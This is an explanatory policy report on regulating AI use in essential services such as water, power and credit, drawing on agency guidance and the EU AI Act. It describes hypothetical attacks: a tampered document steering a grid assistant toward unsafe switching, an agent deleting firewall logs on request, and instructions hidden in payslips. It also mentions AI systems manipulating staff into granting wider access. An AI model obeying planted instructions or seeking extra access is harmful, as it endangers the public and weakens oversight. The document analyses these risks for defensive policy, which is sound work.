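# Regulating the use of AI models in essential services while their capabilities grow quickly

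## How AI models enter essential services

An essential service is a public or commercial service whose failure quickly harms many people, such as power, water, health care, payments or welfare benefits. The organisations that run these services have begun to use general-purpose AI models, which can read documents, write text and computer code, and operate other programs. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and their makers replace them every few months. Governments must decide whether to regulate this use of AI now, while the models are changing quickly, or wait until they know more about what goes wrong.

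A water utility is a good example because its work ranges from paperwork to physically dangerous operations. It draws water from a river or reservoir, treats it with chemicals, pumps it through mains and bills households. A model can enter this work in four ways: by advising staff, making decisions about individual customers, acting in office computer systems, or influencing the pumps and valves.

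### Four ways into a water utility

In the mildest case, an AI model only gives advice. For example, a maintenance engineer asks an AI assistant why a pump is vibrating, and the assistant answers from equipment manuals and old repair tickets. A wrong answer does nothing until the engineer acts on it, so the main safeguard is the engineer, along with any sign-off the utility already requires before anyone alters equipment. How well the engineer catches errors depends on how much time and knowledge they have. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical case on an electricity grid. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like ordinary procedure. Someone in the control room, short of time and worn down by alarms,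 accepts it. An out-of-date manual could lead to the same bad advice without an attacker. The utility may not know that staff are taking such advice, because they can consult unapproved public chatbots, a practice the survey calls shadow AI.

Errors in decisions about customers are harder to notice. Suppose the utility uses a model to judge who qualifies for a reduced tariff, or which unpaid accounts should be put forward for disconnection. An error harms one household without interrupting anyone else's water or setting off an alarm. The customer is often the first person who could notice, but sees only one letter and may not know that a model was involved. Staff who review a sample of decisions can find the same mistake repeated across several thousand accounts, which no single customer can see. Without these reviews or a working appeals process, the error can continue for years.

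An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with software tools. In a water utility's offices, an agent might order treatment chemicals, schedule repair crews and update customer records. The damage it can do depends on its permissions, meaning what the utility has authorised it to do with the tools and data it can reach. By the time anyone reads about an agent's mistake, the order has usually gone out or the crew has started digging in the wrong street. A spending cap or an approval step can stop some of these errors beforehand. Otherwise, an employee has to catch them later, for example by noticing that a delivery looks odd. The utility can restore an overwritten record from a backup, but it may struggle to recover a payment.

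The most serious risks arise when a model influences physical equipment. A model might set pump speeds, or send a recommended chlorine dose straight to the controller that applies it. Too little chlorine lets bacteria through, too much is hazardous, and a sudden change in pressure can burst a main. Independent sensors and fixed limits in the control system may catch a mistake, but people may not notice it in time. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, distinguishes passive systems from active ones. Staff can put a passive system's recommendations through the checks they already use for any change to the plant, but an active system directly influences control, so problems can escalate before anyone at the plant is aware of them. False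 alarms are also a problem because they can shut down equipment unnecessarily and distract the people watching it.

A model can easily shift from one of these uses to another. An engineer who accepts every recommendation out of habit has handed control to the model in practice, whatever the procedure manual requires. Similarly, giving an office agent a login to the treatment works makes it a control system.

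### Where the models sit

The computers that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology, to distinguish them from office information technology. At the water utility, they include the flow sensors, the small industrial controllers that open and close valves, and the control room screens. Much of this equipment is old, and some of it has to respond within strict time limits that an AI system may not meet.

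Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which arranges devices in levels by how close they are to the physical process. CISA and its partners used it in December 2025 to show where AI fits. The middle column below applies their levels to a waterworks.

| Level | At a water utility | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Flow and chlorine sensors, valve motors | Sensor readings supply training data for predictive models |
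| 1: local controllers | Controllers that run a single pump or valve | Small pre-trained models spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens for one treatment process | Predictive models flag early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Stored operating history for the whole works | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to staff |
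| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, purchasing, customer records | Language models and agents improve office workflows; models analyse plant data alongside office data |

A predictive model learns from past sensor readings to make a narrow prediction, such as the chance that a bearing will fail within a month. A language model takes in and produces text on almost any subject, and its engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. According to CISA, in December 2025 predictive models typically worked at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies' examples include both established and potential uses, so they show where models fit but not how many utilities use them.

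In that account, the general-purpose models were mostly in the office, and their mistakes could reach a pump only through a person or a data link. This separation may not last. Equipment makers already sell control devices with built-in AI, some of which need an internet connection, and the agencies expected more devices with AI that can modify control. A utility could therefore acquire a model by replacing a worn-out part. By August 2026, Thapa and colleagues had described frontier AI as increasingly present in the operational environments of infrastructure, with adoption outpacing the methods for checking it.

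### Rules on the model and rules on its use

The operator and the supplier share responsibility for what a model does at the waterworks. The operator is the organisation that runs the service, here the utility. The supplier is the company that provides the model or the cloud service it runs on. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between the deployer, which uses an AI system, and the provider, which makes it.

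A government can regulate how a model is made or released, or how a service uses it. The first kind of rule applies to the supplier, who might have to test the model for dangerous abilities before selling it. Rules on use apply to the operator and might cover which permissions the model gets, who must approve its actions, and how the service keeps running when somebody switches the model off.

Rules on use are needed because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Suppose a model gets one answer in a thousand badly wrong. If a utility uses it to draft notices about roadworks, an editor will probably catch a bad notice, and if not, the utility can correct it the next day. If the same model sets a chlorine dose once a minute, it makes 1,440 decisions a day, and the utility should expect more than one bad decision a day on average. The two jobs differ in how many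 people an error reaches, whether anyone has time to check, and whether the utility can undo the result. A supplier can measure the error rate before release, but it cannot know what every future customer will connect the model to.

An operator can therefore reduce the danger without changing the model. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and how far the consequences of an error can spread. The operator does this through narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval for certain actions and a way to roll changes back. However, the operator rarely knows how the supplier built the model. If the supplier updates it, a system that the utility tested in March may behave differently in June, even though nobody at the utility has changed a setting. This is the main reason rules on suppliers matter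 to essential services.

### How fast the models change

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying the pace of development at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier rate (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), which was the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

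The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders cannot settle the figure because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers, which make up only part of running a waterworks. Even a figure of 1.4 would be a problem for regulators, though, because experience from 2024 and 2025 would then lead them to underestimate how quickly the next model will differ from the current one.

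The price of using AI models is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a capability first appears, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to under fivefold two years later. An earlier estimate, from Thompson (2025) in *The Price of Progress*, was lower, at five to ten times a year. Neither figure includes the wages of the people who check a model's work, so a utility's total costs will fall more slowly.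 But a use that was too expensive in one budget can cost very little in the next, so models will spread to more tasks.

A third measure is the length of software task a model can finish, judged by how long the task takes a human programmer. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that length was about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Stronger models have come out since.

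Laws change more slowly than AI models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's public release. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, the best models were somewhere between the 4-minute and the 40-minute mark, and a year and a half later they had reached 12 hours. Such a law can remain useful if its rules don't depend on what models can do. For example, a rule about who must approve a change to the chlorine dose makes as much sense with a strong model as with a weak one, but a rule that lists what models can and cannot do reliably would have needed rewriting several times before it took effect.

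### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can change a new technology cheaply, but it cannot yet foresee the effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

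The water utility could face the same dilemma. In its first year with an AI scheduler, it can stop using the system in an afternoon, but it has little idea which of the scheduler's errors will matter. Five years later, it has a long record of errors but may have nobody left who can schedule the crews by hand, a condition known as lock-in.

Rapid progress could worsen the dilemma in two ways. Each new model makes records of past errors a poorer guide to future ones, so regulators get useful knowledge later. Falling prices lead services to use models for more of their work sooner, so lock-in may come earlier. A government would then have less time, and conceivably none, in which it knows enough to regulate well and can still do so easily. The strength of each effect is an open question, and much of the disagreement over policy depends on the answer.

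There are four main positions in that disagreement. Some people would set limits now on what AI may do in essential services, and require a tested way of running without it, before operators come to depend on it. Others think existing safety and liability law already covers most of the harm, and would have governments learn from real use before adding to it. A third group would legislate early but make the rules easy to revise, with fixed review dates and technical details that a regulator can change without a new statute. A fourth group would have regulators directly supervise the companies that provide models and cloud services, because many operators rely on the same few suppliers.

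## The case for limits before services depend on AI

People who would set limits now argue mainly that essential services are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe, and that once the services depend on it, changing course will be slow and expensive. They therefore want governments to set conditions while a service can still reject the technology or demand a different version. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky make this case for critical infrastructure in the United States in *Load-Bearing* (2026). Critical infrastructure is the legal category for systems that a state lists as vital, and it covers most essential services.

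Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity grid that shows what such limits would involve. A company that runs a high-voltage transmission network buys an AI assistant from a vendor. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, notices from equipment makers and the company's own procedures. Staff use it to sort incidents by urgency, plan maintenance and get advice on running the grid. That advice can include switching, which means opening or closing circuit breakers to reroute power or isolate a line for repair.

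### The argument from timing

The argument starts from the claim that adoption has outrun safeguards. Pendleton and colleagues see few guardrails around AI that is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. In the introduction to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom write that AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work, yet they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If their description of current use is accurate, some operators have already gone further than their own governments' security experts advise, though it is unclear how many.

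The next premise is that essential services will depend more on AI. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. At the transmission company, this could happen without anyone deciding on it, as engineers who can plan maintenance by hand retire and the company hires fewer replacements. AI also depends on essential services, since data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. A large power failure could disable the AI that the company was relying on to restore power.

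Once services depend on AI, the decision to use it is hard to reverse. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities gradually began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber attacks ever since. They think the stakes are higher this time because a failed AI control system at a utility could cut off power or water, whereas a failed model at a bank might produce an unneeded fraud alert. The comparison shows how a series of convenient decisions can leave an industry with a lasting problem. It is weaker evidence that early rules would have helped, because a regulator in 1995 would have had to foresee attacks that hardly anyone was planning. It also doesn't settle whether services can give up a technology once they have organised their work around it.

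If these premises hold, conditions are easiest to set now. Before the transmission company signs a contract, it can insist, with some negotiation, that the assistant works from a copy of the grid data, that the vendor announces updates in advance, and that company staff can switch the assistant off themselves. Five years later, a scheduling program may be using the assistant's output directly, crews' rosters may depend on that schedule, and the vendor will know that the company cannot easily leave. Getting the same terms would then require rebuilding software and retraining staff.

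Pendleton and colleagues add that AI investment has enough momentum to cover the cost of making services more resilient, though only for a limited time. But they also say this investment is concentrated in a handful of private companies. Operators would bear most of the cost of drills and spare staff, and a small water utility may receive little of that investment.

Even if early limits are easy to impose, a government still has to know which ones to set, which is the other half of the Collingridge dilemma. Supporters of early limits therefore look for measures that would be useful however the models turn out to fail.

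### The state of vulnerability

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reach a similar conclusion by studying loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Most of the concrete scenarios they found in the literature were serious but possible to contain, at potentially great cost. Two of these took place in critical infrastructure: a large-scale electricity outage and catastrophic failures across several sectors.

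Stix and colleagues argue that AI systems will become more capable, and that organisations will have stronger economic and strategic reasons to use them in sensitive settings and give them wider access. Even if operators are careful at first, they will relax their limits over time because each relaxation brings some gain. Eventually a highly capable system will have enough access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong, or will be able to get that access for itself. Stix and colleagues call this a "state of vulnerability".

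The harm could then start with misalignment, where a system pursues goals that differ from what people intended, or with what Stix and colleagues call pure malfunction, such as an unforeseen software error. Solving misalignment would not remove the risk of malfunction, and nobody can prove in advance that a complex system will never malfunction. Stix and colleagues conclude that a society in this state would probably face a loss of control eventually, and could only hold it off with continuous safeguards, including testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

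How soon "eventually" comes depends on the annual chance of a serious malfunction. Suppose it is 1%, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of at least one malfunction in *n* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% over ten years and 40% over fifty. If the annual chance is one in 10,000, these figures fall to 0.1% and 0.5%. A malfunction is certain in the long run in both cases, but a government would respond to them very differently. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the probability. They noted in November 2025 that experts appeared to agree that the AI of the time was not capable enough to cause a loss of control. Models have improved considerably since then, so that judgement may no longer hold.

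The prediction that operators will relax their limits may matter more to regulators than the prediction of disaster. If a bank's rivals save money by giving their AI agents more authority, the bank will find it hard to keep stricter limits alone. A legal limit binds all the banks. The transmission company probably has no direct competitor, but its owners and its price regulator will still press it to cut costs. So there is some reason to put limits into law even where operators are sensible today.

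### Limits on context, affordances and permissions

Many proposals for controlling AI depend on measuring what a model can do. Stix and colleagues think policymakers cannot yet rely on such measurements, because researchers disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control, what those abilities consist of, and how strong they must be to pose a danger. They instead propose limiting three features of a system's surroundings.

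The risk of using an AI system depends partly on its deployment context, meaning where an organisation uses it and what for. In a military setting, transliterating archive documents carries far less risk than helping to select targets. Summarising a manual is a low-stakes use of the grid assistant, but advising engineers during a major disturbance is high-stakes because the grid is complex, a mistake could have severe effects, and there is little time to correct one. Stix and colleagues want operators to check whether a fault could spread to connected systems. They would also rule out a few uses altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

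Affordances are the means a system has of acting on the world, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code. For each one, the operator asks whether the task requires it. The grid assistant needs manuals and tickets, but not an email account or a connection to the circuit breakers. Without that connection, even a more capable model would have no direct control over the breakers.

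Permissions further limit what the system can do with whatever it can reach. For example, the assistant might be allowed to read and draft tickets in the ticketing system but not close them. Stix and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that each user or program should have only the access its task requires. Permissions are easier to change than connections, because an administrator can widen them in a minute, perhaps by accident, whereas somebody has to build a missing connection.

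Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing all three at fixed intervals and whenever the risk changes. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed staff into granting them more access. One precaution would be to prevent the engineers who work with the assistant every day from widening its permissions themselves.

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which overlaps with this scheme but focuses more on what happens after an error. They would make it the default for AI in any infrastructure task that is high-risk, critical to safety or irreversible. The operator specifies what the system may observe, recommend, modify or physically control, and keeps the advisory functions separate from the controls. The operator also decides in advance how uncertain the system can be before a person has to step in, and which state the equipment should return to if the AI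 fails.

The table below applies these ideas to the grid assistant. The particular division of tasks is only illustrative.

| Task | What the assistant may do | Who approves | With the assistant switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Read approved copies of documents and cite the source and date | Engineering staff approve each new source | Staff search the same documents |
| Planning maintenance | Draft plans and work orders | The maintenance planner | Planners work from the last agreed schedule |
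| Sorting incidents | Rank and summarise alarms without hiding any | The shift engineer decides how to respond | Alarms appear in their usual order |
| Switching | Recommend a step and cite the written procedure | The control-room engineer, after checking separate instruments | Engineers follow the written procedure |
| Changing the settings that disconnect faulty equipment | Nothing | Specialist engineers, working without the assistant | Work continues as before |

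These limits would hinder the attack that Thapa and colleagues describe, in which a tampered document leads to unsafe switching advice. Because the assistant reads only approved copies, the attacker first has to get the altered document past the engineering staff. The assistant cannot operate the circuit breakers, and the engineer can check separate instruments. If staff discover the alteration, they can restore the previous version of the document. But other programs may already have reused the false information, and switching off the assistant would not remove it from them. The company therefore needs a list of every tool that uses the assistant's output. A software rollback also cannot undo some damage, such as an overheated transformer.

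Operators can switch the assistant off safely only if they have a fallback, a tested way of keeping the service running without it. Thapa and colleagues recommend that operators practise working this way. They also propose measuring the total time from when unsafe behaviour starts to when it is contained. An alarm that sounds within a second is of little use if staff then spend forty minutes working out what it means and finding someone with the authority to act.

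Some of these safeguards are not yet available to buy. Thapa and colleagues list architectures for bounded deployment among the open research problems, and say that many of the supporting tools are still prototypes or adaptations of office technology. A law could already require read-only access, named approvers and regular drills, but it would be premature to require software that reliably detects when a model has become too uncertain and hands control back in time, especially on old equipment.

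### What governments advise

Security agencies already recommend many of these limits. In their principles of December 2025, CISA and its eight partner agencies wrote that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, where safety means physical safety rather than protection from hackers. They were concerned that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and that it can produce plausible but false information. The recommendation is about decisions, so an engineer could still ask the grid assistant to summarise a safety procedure, but the agencies point out that false information can also mislead the people who make the decisions.

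The rest of their advice includes several practical measures:

- Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision.
- Data should flow out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing connection back in.
- AI-enabled processes should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should set performance thresholds that trigger the change.
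- Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as temperature readings or their own senses.
- Contracts should let the operator disable AI features.

The agencies also tell operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job.

Some of this advice will become outdated sooner than the rest. The warning about language models reflects how reliable they were in late 2025, and it may be too strict for better models. The advice to keep a way to return to manual operation will still apply as models improve, because even a very reliable system can lose power or its network connection. A legislature choosing which advice to turn into law would do better to start with the kind that doesn't depend on how good the models are.

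The guidance on agents from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners goes further in one respect, by restricting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks across an organisation, including its offices. The agencies recommend starting with narrow permissions and extending an agent's independence in reversible stages. A person should approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or the operator, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Until testing methods and standards mature, organisations should plan for unexpected behaviour and prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

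One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios shows why they put so much weight on permissions. A company lets an agent install security patches and, for convenience, gives it broad power to change files. A malicious employee who cannot delete the firewall logs directly asks the agent to install a patch and also clean up the logs. The agent deletes the logs, which investigators would need, because its permissions allow it to. A better model might have refused, but narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did.

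Both documents are advice, not law. CISA and its partners state that following theirs is voluntary, and the Australian document describes its contents as general material, not legal advice. Ignoring both would not in itself break any rule, though a transmission company might have duties under other laws, such as the EU's AI Act. Supporters of early limits can argue that the agencies have already done much of the drafting for binding rules. Opponents could reply that each sector has its own safety procedures, as CISA and its partners acknowledge, and that sound advice for most sites can be a bad rule for some.

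### When approval becomes a formality

Most of these schemes rely at some point on a person who can refuse approval. One objection is that this person may end up approving everything. Thapa and colleagues explain that people tend to rely too heavily on automated advice (automation bias) and that AI systems can act faster than anyone can review their actions. The Australian agencies also warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them.

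Better models could make the habit worse. Suppose the grid assistant makes 300 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift, and one in 500 is dangerously wrong. Engineers then see a bad recommendation about every second shift. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, they see one about every seventeen shifts and will probably check less carefully. Say the share of bad recommendations they catch falls from 80% to 20%. Accidental errors still get through less often, in one of every 6,250 recommendations instead of one of every 2,500. But an attacker who plants a false document is now four times as likely to get past the engineer, who misses 80% of bad recommendations instead of 20%. These figures are invented, but they show that a company can have fewer accidents while becoming easier to attack.

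Approval also suits some tasks better than others. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four arrangements for infrastructure. In the first three, a system acts alone within fixed safety limits, acts while a person watches and can interrupt, or waits for a person's approval. In the fourth, people set the goals and limits, and the AI works only within them. Sharma and Pursiainen would require approval for restoring service or reconfiguring a network, where an error could cause major harm. They would let a system act alone to balance electrical loads within milliseconds, which is too fast for people, provided that engineers have built in adequate safeguards. They would use the fourth arrangement in a crisis, when someone has to answer for difficult trade-offs.

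Approval is also likely to be least reliable in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and too much information impair human judgement, while AI systems struggle with situations unlike those in their training data. An engineer facing a spreading blackout may therefore have to assess a doubtful recommendation with little time and too many alarms. Sharma and Pursiainen base their scheme on earlier research and international standards, not on trials in control rooms, so it does little to help estimate how often an engineer would catch a mistake.

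Supporters of limits can reply that this is a reason to use approval sparingly. The Australian agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so that people review the ones where an error would do serious damage. If the grid assistant needed approval for five switching steps in a shift instead of 300 assorted recommendations, the engineer could check each one properly. Thapa and colleagues add that operators have to design and practise human control, and cannot assume it exists just because someone has the formal power to intervene. A company could test this by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows is wrong and recording how often engineers reject it.

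The objection is valid against a law that requires little more than human approval, because a company could comply by paying someone to click a button. A regulator should give more weight to safeguards that do not depend on an engineer's attention at three in the morning: keeping the AI disconnected from the breakers, fixed limits in the equipment and a practised fallback.

### What defenders could lose

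Stix and colleagues concede that restricting a system's access also makes it less useful. This drawback could be serious for cyber security. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026), a report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and the security community. The coalition says attackers are using AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers too quickly for traditional defences to keep up, and it wants US policy to enable defences that use AI in operational technology. A rule that limited operators to using AI for low-risk tasks could leave them at a disadvantage, because attackers will not observe the same limit.

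Thapa and colleagues describe the same imbalance. An attacker can try an AI tool and discard it if it fails, while a defender has to meet requirements for timing, false alarms, record-keeping and human checks. Procurement and internal approval delay the defender further. Limits on AI would add to these delays unless regulators wrote them with defence in mind.

Much defensive work, however, needs no control over equipment. According to Thapa and colleagues, frontier AI can help sort alerts, summarise incidents, rank vulnerabilities, investigate anomalies and train staff. The transmission company could allow all of this with read-only access. The Australian agencies' wording is a bigger obstacle to this work than bounded deployment. Taken literally, the restriction to non-sensitive tasks would prevent an agent from using a list of the grid's unrepaired weaknesses, which is highly sensitive.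 A law that copies this wording should include an exception for security work under strict controls.

Automatic responses are a harder case. If an intruder reaches a substation controller, an AI system could disconnect it in seconds, while a person might need half an hour. But a false alarm could cut off healthy equipment, and Thapa and colleagues warn that attackers might trigger a protective system to make a disturbance worse. One compromise is to authorise a few narrow, reversible responses in advance. The company might let an agent disconnect an office laptop but require an engineer's approval before it isolates a substation controller. A fast attack could still succeed before the engineer answers. Whether that risk is smaller than the risk of false disconnections probably varies by service, and Thapa and colleagues note that public evidence is uneven across sectors. A single national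 rule on automatic responses would therefore be harder to justify than a rule requiring every operator to have a tested fallback.

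## The European Union's high-risk rules and their postponement

European lawmakers have turned some of these limits into law, but most do not apply yet. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lists uses of AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Systems intended for those uses are high-risk and need checks before and after they enter service. Most of these checks were due to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

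### How a use becomes high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways. One applies to AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The other applies to any system whose intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. Two of these areas cover most essential services:

- The critical infrastructure entry covers AI that serves as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
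- The entry on essential private and public services covers decisions about individuals: whether they qualify for public benefits, whether they are creditworthy, the terms on which they get life or health insurance, and how urgently they need emergency help.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. This definition is hard to apply to general-purpose systems, which have no single purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose treating such a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many providers market general-purpose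 products for recruitment and public-sector decisions, so the test could be hard to meet. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

Whether a utility's AI system counts as high-risk depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

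The European Commission's draft, published two months earlier, is narrower. For critical infrastructure, it would count only components that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and only where a member state has formally identified the operator as a critical entity. It would exclude AI used solely for cyber security. The table shows some examples from the draft and the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* web page.

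| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water and gas | A pressure sensor in a water-monitoring system | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, where separate safety systems remain in place |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Warning the control room of a possible outage |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to live traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the lights |
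| Public benefits | Flagging applications for a fraud investigation | Sending an application to the right office |
| Credit | Scoring a person who applies for a mortgage | Detecting forged identity documents |

The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. Detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but the European Commission excludes a tool that detects anomalies for a human operator to check. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because it considers the link to harm indirect, though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. Under the July definition, the test is whether a failure would endanger people or property, which could lead to a different answer. The grid assistant in the previous section, which recommends switching steps for an engineer to approve, could be either high-risk or excluded.

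Under the draft, regulators should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A backup makes the AI less dangerous, but an operator might avoid the high-risk duties because it has a good backup, and those duties would then not require it to keep the backup working.

### The exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it does not materially influence a decision. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of the following:

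- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by type.
- It improves finished human work, for example by clarifying the wording of a decision without changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the relevant legal provisions.

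A system loses the exemption if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or behaviour. Having a human approver does not make a system exempt. The Commission argues that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

The Commission's examples from benefits offices show how fine the distinctions can be. A chatbot that gives a case handler an applicant's age would be exempt, while one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility would be high-risk. The Commission would also exempt a tool that summarises medical reports, if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This condition is easily broken, because a busy case handler who trusts the summaries may stop opening the reports, and a diagnosis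 missing from a summary can then change the decision.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission proposed to abolish the registration requirement. Lawmakers kept a shorter version, so regulators can still see which providers have exempted themselves.

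### One credit-scoring tool and its duties

Suppose a bank buys access to a general-purpose language model and builds a tool that scores applicants for consumer loans from their payslips and bank statements. Loan officers use the score to make their decisions. The tool is high-risk because it establishes a credit score for individuals, and the Article 6(3) exemptions do not apply because scoring people's finances is profiling. Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, but in the Commission's view fraud detection must be the system's main purpose. The bank could not rely on this exception just because the tool also spots forged payslips.

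Because the bank made the tool, it is both the provider and the operator and has the duties of both. If it had bought a finished tool, the vendor would have had the provider's duties. The company that supplies the underlying model must agree in writing to give the bank the information and technical access it needs to comply. But if the bank adapts a finished AI assistant whose maker has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, that maker does not have to hand over its documentation.

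The bank begins with risk management, identifying how the tool could harm applicants, including through foreseeable misuse, and deciding how to reduce each risk. For example, the model might mishandle irregular income and score freelancers too low. The bank tests the tool against measures it chose beforehand and keeps reviewing the risks for as long as the tool is in use.

The data used to train and test the tool must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The bank also has to look for bias. This is difficult with a general-purpose model, because the bank usually cannot inspect the supplier's training data. But it can check any loan records it used to adapt the model, and it can test the finished tool on past applications. The Act lets the bank use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to find and correct bias if no other data will do and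 strict safeguards are in place.

The bank must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, and the tool must automatically log its operation. A useful log would show which version of the model scored an applicant, so that an investigator could reconstruct a disputed decision.

The Act's human oversight rules require the bank to design the tool so that loan officers can understand its limits, override a score and stop the system. They also require measures to keep officers aware of automation bias. But they set no minimum share of bad scores that officers must catch, so officers' approval could still become a formality.

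The tool must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and withstand errors and attacks, such as an applicant hiding instructions to the model in the text of a digital payslip. Lawmakers set no figure for appropriate accuracy and left such details to technical standards, which is one reason the whole timetable was later delayed.

The bank assesses whether the tool meets all these requirements before using it. For credit scoring and critical infrastructure, the Act allows providers to do this without an outside examiner. The bank then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the EU's CE mark and registers the tool. A regulator can inspect the documents later, but it may have no reason to do so until someone complains.

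As the operator, the bank has to follow the instructions for use, appoint trained staff with the authority to oversee the tool, and monitor how it performs. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case. If the decision significantly affects an applicant, they can ask the bank to explain the tool's role.

The bank must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the tool. It must describe whom the tool will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. It must then send the result to the regulator. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services have the same duty for most Annex III uses. Safety components in critical infrastructure are exempt, so a water utility would not need this assessment for an AI pressure sensor.

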